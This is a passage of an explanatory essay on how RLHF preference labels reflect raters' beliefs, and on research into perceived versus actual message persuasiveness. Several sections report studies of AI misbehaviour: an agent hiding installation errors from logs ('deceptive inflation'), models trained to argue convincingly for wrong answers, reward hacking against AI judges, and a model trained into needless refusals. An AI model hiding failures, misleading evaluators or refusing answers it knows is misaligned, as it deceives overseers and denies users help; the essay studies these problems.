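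A deeper disagreement concerns what raters are comparing. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and video games, where a rater watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. They usually assumed that she prefers the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the partial returns of the two clips, the models are

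$$P_{\text{return}}(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(R + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given position. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step and begins five steps from its goal, so that $V^*(\text{start})$ is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The regret model therefore expects raters to choose the first clip 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

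Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rules of a game about a delivery van. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

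The choice of model matters because developers infer rewards from labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. A reward model can then fit the labels and still misrepresent what the raters valued. The problem is smaller in ordinary chat training, where a rater usually judges one complete response and the difference between regret and partial return largely disappears. It could become important again if raters compare long stretches of work by AI agents, where outcomes can depend on luck as well as on the quality of the decisions.

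### How the question changes the answer

If people can judge either outcomes or decisions, developers might be able to influence which they report. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They taught every participant the same rewards, so any difference between groups would come from how people turned those rewards into choices.

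In one experiment, only the question differed between groups. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the partial return model. The question about decisions had no significant effect, but with nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. In a version of the game with random events, a question was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it moved their choices significantly towards the regret model, which judges decisions.

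Training had a larger effect. Participants who learned to calculate partial return or regret, and practised choosing by it, followed the model they had learned significantly more closely than untrained participants did. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved trained participants to an unfamiliar game, only the partial return training still had a significant effect. They suspect that calculating regret in a new setting was too tiring. Each group had only ten people, and nobody in the study judged written responses.

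Still, the experiments show that people who know and value the same things can give different preferences depending on how they are asked or trained. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people change their judgements when they think an AI system will learn from them, sometimes going against their own view to teach it a norm. For written responses, "Which is better?", "Which is more accurate?" and "Which would you rather receive?" may also measure different things, and a reward model trained on the answers would reflect those differences.

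Rewording has its limits, though. A developer who wanted labels to record adoption could ask "Which response convinced you more?", but people are poor judges of how much a message has changed their minds, as Graham and Coppock found. A persuasion experiment avoids the problem through its design as well as its question:

| | Preference label | Persuasion measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Which of these responses is better? | How likely is this claim to be true, or how far do you support this policy? |
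| **Object judged** | The text of two responses to the same prompt | A claim or policy, which people can judge without having read the message |
| **Baseline** | None, since nobody asks what the rater thought about the topic beforehand | The participant's answer to the same question before the message |
| **Comparison** | The other response | People in a control group who did not receive the message |
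| **Timing** | Once, after reading both responses | Before and after the message, and sometimes again weeks or months later |
| **Unit** | A choice, which the reward model turns into a difference in log odds | Points on a scale, often from 0 to 100, or standard deviations |

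## How a rater's beliefs enter a quality judgement

A preference label doesn't record the rater's beliefs, but they can affect which response she picks. The size of this effect depends on how much she values accuracy and on whether the two responses disagree.

### A model of belief in a choice

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a user asks whether Vikings wore horned helmets in battle. Response A states that they did. Response B states that they didn't, and traces the idea to nineteenth-century opera costumes. The value of either response to the rater is

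$$\text{value} = q + w\,b$$

where $b$ is how likely she thinks the response's main claim is, from 0 to 1, after reading both responses. The weight $w$ is how much this matters to her, and $q$ covers everything else, such as clear writing. If $p$ is her belief that Vikings wore the helmets, $b$ is $p$ for response A and $1-p$ for response B. Putting the difference in value into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

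$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + w(2p-1)\big)$$

The rater starts out 80% sure that Vikings wore horned helmets. Response B makes her less confident, and after reading both responses she is 60% sure. With a weight of 4 and no difference in other qualities, response A is ahead by 4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8, so it wins 69% of comparisons. Response B usually loses, even though reading the responses moved her 20 points towards its position. If she had ended at 40%, response B would have won 69% of comparisons.

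| Belief in horned helmets before reading | After reading | Change | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 92% |
| 80% | 60% | −20 | 69% |
| 40% | 60% | +20 | 69% |
| 80% | 40% | −40 | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | −10 | 31% |

The label follows the final belief level. A rater who rose from 40% to 60% chooses response A exactly as often as one who fell from 80% to 60%, although the responses pushed them in opposite directions. Belief change counts only because it alters the final level. If $p_0$ is the starting belief and $\Delta$ the change, the belief term splits into two parts:

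$$w(2p-1) = 2w(p_0 - 0.5) + 2w\Delta$$

For the rater who fell from 80% to 60%, prior agreement adds 2.4 in response A's favour, and the change in belief subtracts 1.6. Response B's argument therefore lowered A's win rate, which would have been 92% if the rater had stayed at 80%. A developer who has only the labels cannot detect this effect, because nobody recorded the rater's starting belief. If raters start at 50%, prior agreement adds nothing, and the labels favour whichever response moved them. The further they start from 50%, the more the labels favour the response they already agreed with, a pattern that researchers have also looked for in real preference data.

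Suppose both responses deny the horned helmets. Then $b$ is the same for both, so the belief term cancels and the rater's choice depends only on the responses' other qualities. This is true whether her belief in the helmets fell from 80% to 10% while reading or she still thinks both responses are wrong.

The two responses can also make different claims that the rater doubts. The rater comparing dates for the obscure treaty gave one date a 40% chance of being right and the other 20%. With a weight of 4 on accuracy, the difference is again 0.8, so she would pick the likelier date 69% of the time even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Instructions to put accuracy first would raise the weight, and at a weight of 20 she would pick that date 98% of the time.

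These labels are not enough to infer a rater's beliefs. A win rate of 69% fits a rater who is 60% sure and gives belief a weight of 4, one who is 90% sure and gives it a weight of 1, or one who gives it no weight and finds response A better written.

Real raters may not behave like this. In the model, each rater has a definite belief, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research in which people construct their preferences on the spot from contextual cues. Some raters may also like a response because it changed their minds. If the rater gave the change itself a weight of $v$, response B would gain 0.2$v$ in the original example and would win most comparisons once $v$ exceeded 4. Whether raters do this is an empirical question, and the answer matters a good deal for whether preference training rewards persuasion.

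### Rewarding what the rater thinks happened

Formal work on RLHF has mostly examined beliefs about what an AI system did, which matter when the rater sees only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater who sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of events $s$ produced it. She then judges the observation by the return she expects:

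$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s), \qquad P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G_{\text{obs}}(o) - G_{\text{obs}}(o')]\big)$$

$G(s)$ is the true return, the total reward for what actually happened, and $\beta$ is how reliably the rater picks the option with the higher expected return. Standard RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

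In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA costs 5. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If it does so and the installation fails, there is a further penalty $r$ for hiding the failure, but the log looks just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. On seeing such a log, the rater believes with probability $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure. If $r$ is 1 and $p_H$ is 50%, the possible outcomes without CUDA are:

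| What happened after the drivers | What the log contains | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA failed and the agent logged the error | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |

With $\beta$ taken as 1, a rater who knew the facts would choose the hidden failure over the logged one 27% of the time, while a rater going by the logs chooses it 88% of the time. If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that hides its errors earns 3 points on average but appears to earn 4.5, while an agent that logs them both earns and appears to earn 3.5. RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides its errors.

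A more suspicious rater would prevent this. The hidden failure looks better than the logged one only when $1 - p_H(5+r) > -4$, which means

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

When $r$ is 1, the rater's choices favour honest logging only if the rater is at least 83% sure that a log showing no errors hides a failure. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, and the agents switched to honest logging at the threshold this formula predicts.

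Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation". An agent does this if, compared with the best possible agent, it makes the rater overestimate its return by more on average and also looks better to her. In a second failure, "overjustification", the agent reduces the rater's underestimates but earns a lower true return. Their analogy is a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was sound and leaves no time to plan the next step. In one simulation, the rater thought there was only a 10% chance that a quiet log meant a successful installation, and the agent learned to produce long logs that she didn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that when each event always produces the same observation, an agent that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures.

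The Viking question differs in that the rater can read every word of both responses. What she can't see is whether they are true. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cover both situations by describing behaviour as a list of features. The rater's judgement is

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how far she believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much she likes it. One of their examples is a mathematical proof, which a rater may read in full without having the competence to tell whether it is correct. The helmet model is a simple case of this formula, in which truth is the only feature the rater is unsure about.

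Lang and Forré suggest using raters' beliefs to interpret their feedback. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the raters thought they had seen a grasp, the developers could conclude that raters value grasping, and could then reward actual grasps. Developers would need to know what the raters believed, and even that may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so developers cannot tell from the rater's choices whether she values the two successes equally. Lang and colleagues took four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed and tried training that accounted for the rater's beliefs, which found the best behaviour in three of them.

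### Separating goals from beliefs

A rater may also choose according to what she thinks will happen next. If she watches short clips of chess games, she may prefer one in which a player captures the queen, because she expects that player to win. A learner that ignores this expectation could conclude that she likes capturing queens for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate of the future to the rewards earned so far:

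$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for each step and represents what the rater wants. $V(s_T)$ is her estimate of the further reward from the position where the clip ends, and it can be wrong. The partial return model leaves this estimate out. The regret model of Knox and colleagues includes expectations about the future but assumes they are correct.

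Suppose a robot stands on the second square in a row of six, with treasure on the last square, and it loses 1 point for every step. In one clip it steps left once, and in the other it steps right twice. A person who thinks the left edge is a wall expects five more steps after the left clip and two after the right clip, so she scores them −6 and −4. Another person thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. He expects one more step after the left clip and two after the right clip, so he scores them −2 and −4. She chooses the left clip 12% of the time and he chooses it 88% of the time, though both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. If the edge is a wall, a learner that uses the regret model and assumes everyone knows about the wall will infer from his choices that he likes the left edge for its own sake.

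Marklund and Van Roy prove that the bootstrapped return avoids this mistake under two main assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. They also require that a clip's influence on that imagined future fades with time. Under these conditions, some pair of $r$ and $V$ fits her choices, and the $r$ in any pair that fits expresses her goals.

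Marklund and Van Roy tested this in simulation on a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but only one believed it could pass through the walls. The researchers fitted $r$ and $V$ to each person's choices separately and recovered the same reward function from both. With about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because $V$ is then equal for both and cancels. The belief term cancels in the same way when two responses make the same claim.

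*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents a simple environment in which even a slight confusion between what people want and how they expect to get it produces very bad behaviour.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied how human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their choices between clips. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but if she is wrong, her label may teach the car to drive off the edge. In their experiment, priming people to expect a more or less capable agent significantly changed their preferences.

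Marklund and Van Roy's method is harder to apply to written responses. Their learner is given many clips that combine different steps with different end points, so it can separate $r$ from $V$. A rater usually judges a written response once, as a whole. Developers could estimate the other qualities from pairs of responses that make the same claim, then see how choices differ when the claims conflict. The remainder would still be $w(2p-1)$, which mixes the rater's belief with the weight she gives it. The simplest way to separate those is to ask her how likely she thinks the claim is to be true.

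### When the question is whether an answer is correct

Some raters only have to judge whether an answer is correct, so when they approve an answer, they are reporting that they believe it. In the helmet model, such a rater would ignore $q$ and approve any answer she thought more than 50% likely to be right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this kind of question to test whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. For this task they used two different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). In the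 programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem and was rewarded if the program passed two simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then gave evaluators 250 questions per task, with outputs from the models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

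| | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, general reward model** | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| **Reading, task-specific reward model** | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| **Programming** | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

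The models' correctness barely changed after training, but they got better at inventing supporting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

Nobody asked the evaluators what they believed before reading an output, so their answers record levels of belief rather than changes in belief. For the reading task, the last column of the table still comes close to a persuasion experiment. It includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and each question had two options, so both versions must have argued for the same wrong answer. Evaluators saw each question once, without knowing which version had written the argument. The increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore good evidence that the later arguments were more convincing.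 A rater comparing the two arguments side by side would have had one belief about their shared answer, and that belief would have favoured neither argument. Showing the two arguments to different people reveals a difference in persuasion that a preference label can miss.

The confidence ratings are less informative because of how Wen and colleagues paid for them. An evaluator who claimed to be certain about a program earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who said they were unsure earned $2. Someone guessing at random would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. The payments do encourage evaluators to pick the verdict they think is more likely to be right, which is all the approval rates require.

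Later work cast doubt on the training. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the study's code cut the reading passages so short that the model could not have answered about 86% to 88% of the questions from them. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

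The critics attribute the original result to the missing text, but their follow-up test complicates this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or prompting may therefore have contributed. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. The original researchers defend the setup as realistic in a reply included in one version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies have to cut long texts and that human raters under time pressure cannot check a long article either.

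The criticism mainly affects what the study shows about ordinary RLHF. The evaluators had the passages and still approved far more wrong answers after training, so a model can learn to raise people's belief in wrong answers without becoming more accurate. Whether it learns this probably depends on whether giving correct answers is an easier way to earn reward, as it seems to have been once the models could read the passages.

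More recent experiments use AI judges as the evaluators. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging only whether each final answer was correct. As training continued, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less often with the truth. When the researchers trained a critic to argue against each solution before the judge decided, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, though the critic needed a word limit to stop it from winning by length alone.

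A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", using an AI judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold for acceptance. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated above 0.98. It therefore rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, a correct answer that it rated 0.96.

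That judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On questions that weren't used in training, the trained model then declined to name 98% of such capitals that it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training hadn't erased them. The judge's mistakes about individual answers mostly affected only those same questions. If human raters have a similar effect, a shared doubt about a whole type of claim would do more damage than scattered errors, even when most raters think each claim is probably true.

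### Responses with nothing to believe

Many prompts don't ask for a claim. If a user wants a sonnet about a lighthouse, the response has no main claim for $b$ to describe, so the rater's choice depends entirely on $q$. A reward model can learn a lot from labels on such prompts about what people enjoy reading, but nothing about what would change their minds.

Fiction can still contain claims. A rater who knows that potatoes came from the Americas may mark down a story in which medieval Venetians eat them, if the user asked for historical accuracy. She would probably accept the potatoes in a fantasy. How much a rater's beliefs affect the rating therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the rater.

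Code style can affect whether a rater believes a program works, because she usually doesn't know whether it does, and a program comes with an implicit claim that it does. If she knew that two programs both passed every test and differed only in their variable names, she could prefer one without believing anything new. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, their model's incorrect programs were more tangled and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly organised and the evaluator soon found the error. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that the limit on program length in the training may have encouraged this dense style. Raters can thus favour code because they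 like how readable it is, but readability can also help them find errors that lower their approval.

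## Do people's ratings of a message predict whether it persuades?

Health campaigners faced this question long before language models became useful. A team planning anti-smoking advertisements may have a dozen drafts but only be able to afford to broadcast two. Testing whether each draft changes anyone's smoking would take months, so the team shows the drafts to some smokers and asks how convincing they are. Their answers measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people say a message is. Actual persuasiveness is how much the message changes the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of the people who receive it. If the drafts that smokers rate as more persuasive also tend to change them more, the team can use the ratings to choose its advertisements.

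### What a persuasiveness rating covers

*Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical rating scale. Each of 3,001 Australian drinkers saw one of three messages, such as "Keep count of your drinks", and rated how far they agreed with six statements about it. Four were about the message's effect on the reader, for example that it "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink". The other two were that the message was easy to understand and that it was believable. Researchers call judgements about a message's effect on the reader "effects perceptions" and judgements about the message itself "message perceptions".

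Three weeks later, 1,749 of the drinkers reported how often they had followed the advice. After adjusting for how often people had already been following it, Jongenelis and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher on effects perceptions was associated with following the advice 0.17 standard deviations more often. The figure for message perceptions was 0.07, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included both kinds of perception. Finding the message easy to understand did not predict behaviour.

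Preference labels resemble message perceptions more than effects perceptions. A rater choosing the better of two responses considers whether they are clear, accurate and useful, and isn't asked how they would affect her own views. Research on perceived persuasiveness is therefore only an indirect guide to preference labels. The labels aren't designed to measure persuasiveness, which people may be unable to judge even when researchers ask them directly. They might still predict it by accident, for instance if raters like detailed answers and detail also persuades.

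Even a direct question about whether a message is persuasive leaves open whom it is supposed to persuade. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), most of the 255 participants had more than one person or group in mind when they judged a message, and those who thought of more people gave higher ratings. A smoker who gives an anti-smoking advertisement 8 out of 10 may mean that it would work on teenagers, while feeling no urge to quit. Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler (2015), in *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness*, complain that researchers have done very little work on what perceived effectiveness means, so their measures differ from study to study.

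### Readers who give high ratings and messages that get them

The best-known evidence in favour of ratings is a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, they found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude (on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means the two tend to rise together). The .41 includes an upward correction for unreliable measurement, so the raw correlations were lower. They concluded that ratings are valuable for planning campaigns.

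In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether ratings help campaigners choose between messages. He gathered 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also the more persuasive one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by effect was −.05.

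Jongenelis and colleagues call the two results mixed, but they don't conflict. Dillard, Weber and Vail's figure is an individual-level correlation. It shows that people who rate messages higher also tend to have more favourable attitudes. O'Keefe's is a message-level correlation, which shows whether messages with higher average ratings are also the ones that persuade more. He later argued that researchers cannot infer the second from the first, whatever its size, and illustrated this with invented scores for three messages. Four people read each message, and each pair of numbers is one reader's rating followed by that reader's score on the persuasion outcome, here an attitude:

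| Message | Rating and attitude of each reader | Average rating | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| **B** | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| **C** | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve readers, the correlation between rating and attitude is .96. But message A has the highest average rating and the lowest average attitude, while message C has the reverse. The correlation between the messages' average ratings and average attitudes is −1.00, so a campaigner who picked the highest-rated message would pick the least persuasive one.

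The arithmetic shows how both can be true. Covariance, the quantity from which a correlation is calculated, splits into a part that comes from differences among readers of the same message and a part that comes from differences between messages. With $P$ for the rating, $A$ for the attitude and $M$ for the message:

$$\text{Cov}(P,A) = E\big[\text{Cov}(P,A \mid M)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(E[P \mid M],\, E[A \mid M]\big)$$

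In O'Keefe's data, the first part is 125 and the second is −2.7, for a total of 122.3. Dividing by the variance, which is 127.7 for both ratings and attitudes, gives a correlation of .96. The negative part barely lowers the correlation because readers of the same message differ by up to 30 points, while the messages' averages differ by at most 4. In data like these, an individual-level correlation comes almost entirely from differences between readers.

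O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls the mistaken inference an atomistic fallacy. It is the reverse of the ecological fallacy, in which someone assumes that a pattern among groups, such as richer American states having more educated residents, also holds among individuals. It also differs from Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation among individuals changes when researchers look at men and women separately. Here the unit of analysis changes from the reader to the message, and the twelve readers are not divided into groups. O'Keefe stresses that the two correlations need not diverge, but researchers cannot tell whether they do from data about individuals.

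Developers who collect preference labels are choosing between texts as well, so they too need the message-level figure. The same scores make this plain. Each reader's rating and attitude can be written as a personal starting value $u_i$ plus something that depends on the message:

$$P_{ij} = u_i + q_j, \qquad A_{ij} = u_i + e_j$$

The starting values are 50, 60, 70 and 80. Message A adds 2 to the rating and subtracts 2 from the attitude, message C does the opposite, and message B changes neither. If one person rates both A and C, her starting value cancels out because it is the same for both. She rates A 4 points higher, even though C would leave her attitude 4 points more favourable. The correlation of .96 came from differences in starting values, which a side-by-side comparison removes.

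### Replies to O'Keefe

The 2018 review drew several replies. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Seth Noar, Joshua Barker and Marco Yzer pointed out that the studies varied widely in their measures and designs. An average over good and bad rating scales could hide that the good ones work. This objection is reasonable, and the Australian drinkers' answers give it some support, since effects perceptions predicted behaviour better than message perceptions did. But that result came from comparing readers rather than messages. O'Keefe cites the Australian research as an example of the fallacy because it uses correlations among individuals to recommend the scale for developing messages.

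Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argue that successful campaigns reinforce the value of ratings in campaign planning. But a successful campaign shows only that the chosen advertisements worked. Crediting the ratings would also require evidence that the rejected drafts would have worked less well.

A later trial comes closer to a proper test. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch vaping prevention advertisements or control videos on three visits. The adolescents rated the advertisements higher than the control videos at the first visit, and those who had seen the advertisements were less susceptible to vaping by the fourth. First-visit ratings also predicted susceptibility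 at every later visit. Ma and colleagues suggest ratings may help campaigners select messages.

The comparison between the two groups is about messages rather than people, and the higher-rated messages were also more persuasive. But adolescents only had to tell finished anti-vaping advertisements from control videos, which is much easier than telling a strong advertisement from a slightly weaker one. Ma and colleagues also found that effects perceptions statistically accounted for the advertisements' entire effect. O'Keefe accepts that such an analysis can help explain why one message persuades more than another, but only after a comparison of the messages has shown that it does.

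### Messages that hardly differ

Perhaps ratings fail to pick the better message because the versions often differ very little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Each study compared two versions of a message that differed in one respect, such as whether it told a story, used humour or mentioned the other side's arguments. Across the 30 such choices they covered, the median effect was a correlation of about .10, equivalent to a Cohen's $d$ of 0.2. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen reader of the better version will have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 56% of the time.

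A writer also could not rely on the choice that was better on average to be better next time. For each design choice, O’Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the effect in 95% of similar future studies. Humour helped on average, with a correlation of .12, but its interval ran from −.30 to .50, so it probably makes messages less persuasive in some settings. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values. One exception was giving more evidence, which had an average effect of .23 and an interval from .04 to .40.

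These figures describe the gap between two versions, and both versions of a message may be very persuasive. They do make O'Keefe's 58% look less damning. When two messages barely differ, an experiment will sometimes name the wrong one as more persuasive, and the ratings will then look wrong for being right. If the ratings pick the truly better message with probability $a$ and the experiment does so with probability $h$, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

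$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

Suppose the experiments correctly identified the more persuasive message in three out of four pairs. Agreement in 58% of pairs would then mean that the ratings were right 66% of the time. But the 58% could also overstate the ratings' accuracy. If the same people rated the messages and reported their attitudes, and one message happened to get more receptive readers, both of its scores would rise and the agreement would be partly due to chance.

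Small differences probably aren't the whole explanation, because other measures work despite them. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects within 317 studies covering 22 design choices. Messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaigner who can't wait to see who quits smoking could therefore learn a good deal by measuring attitudes to smoking, but asking readers what they think of the advertisement seems to be less informative.

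Some messages also differ meaningfully in how much they persuade. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that mostly Democratic American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Among advertisements for the 2018 elections, the average effect on vote choice was 2.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An advertisement one standard deviation above the average therefore had an effect of 3.8 points, and one the same distance below it had an effect of 0.8. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation was 0.3.

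Hewitt and colleagues could not reliably predict which advertisements would be more persuasive. They coded each one for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that scholars and consultants think important. These features explained very little of the variation in persuasiveness, and some that predicted success in 2018 did not in 2020.

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and members of the public to predict which messages would persuade, using 172 texts by political practitioners. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

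Predictions were somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the measured effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups expected the messages to work better than they did. In both cases people were predicting a message's effect on others, not rating it for themselves, but predicting that effect is what a campaigner wants to use ratings for.

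### Which way the influence runs

People who rate a message highly tend to agree with it afterwards. The obvious explanation is that finding a message convincing leads people to change their minds. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard, Shen and Vail, 2007) tested this explanation on five data sets, most of which concerned fear appeals or public service announcements. Each data set covered between 119 and 237 people. The paper mainly compared how well different causal diagrams fitted the correlations in the data. Diagrams in which perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion fitted better than diagrams in which persuasion leads to perceived effectiveness. An experiment with two announcements also supported the first direction.

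If that is right, campaigners might persuade people simply by making a message seem more effective. Others think ratings and beliefs affect each other, and researchers who surveyed 1,128 young people five times during a national tobacco campaign reported evidence of this.

Even if a higher rating does cause an individual reader to be more persuaded, the higher-rated of two messages won't necessarily persuade more. Suppose each extra point on the rating scale adds half a point to a reader's attitude. A message rated 4 points higher would then gain 2 points of attitude from its rating. But it could lose 5 points for another reason, perhaps because its writer cut out the facts to make it more polished.

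O'Keefe offers a different explanation, in which neither causes the other. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting thinks the advertisements make good points, while a committed smoker thinks the same advertisements are stupid. Six months later, the first has quit and the second hasn't. Their ratings predicted what they would do, and would have predicted it even if the advertisements had no effect on anyone.

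Plenty of research fits this account. O'Keefe collects several findings in which people's ratings of a message went with something that was true of them before they saw it. Daily smokers judged pictorial warnings on cigarettes less effective than occasional smokers did. People who had received the HPV vaccine gave higher ratings to messages in favour of it, and more frequent drinkers thought beer advertisements more effective.

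### Marking a message down and still moving towards it

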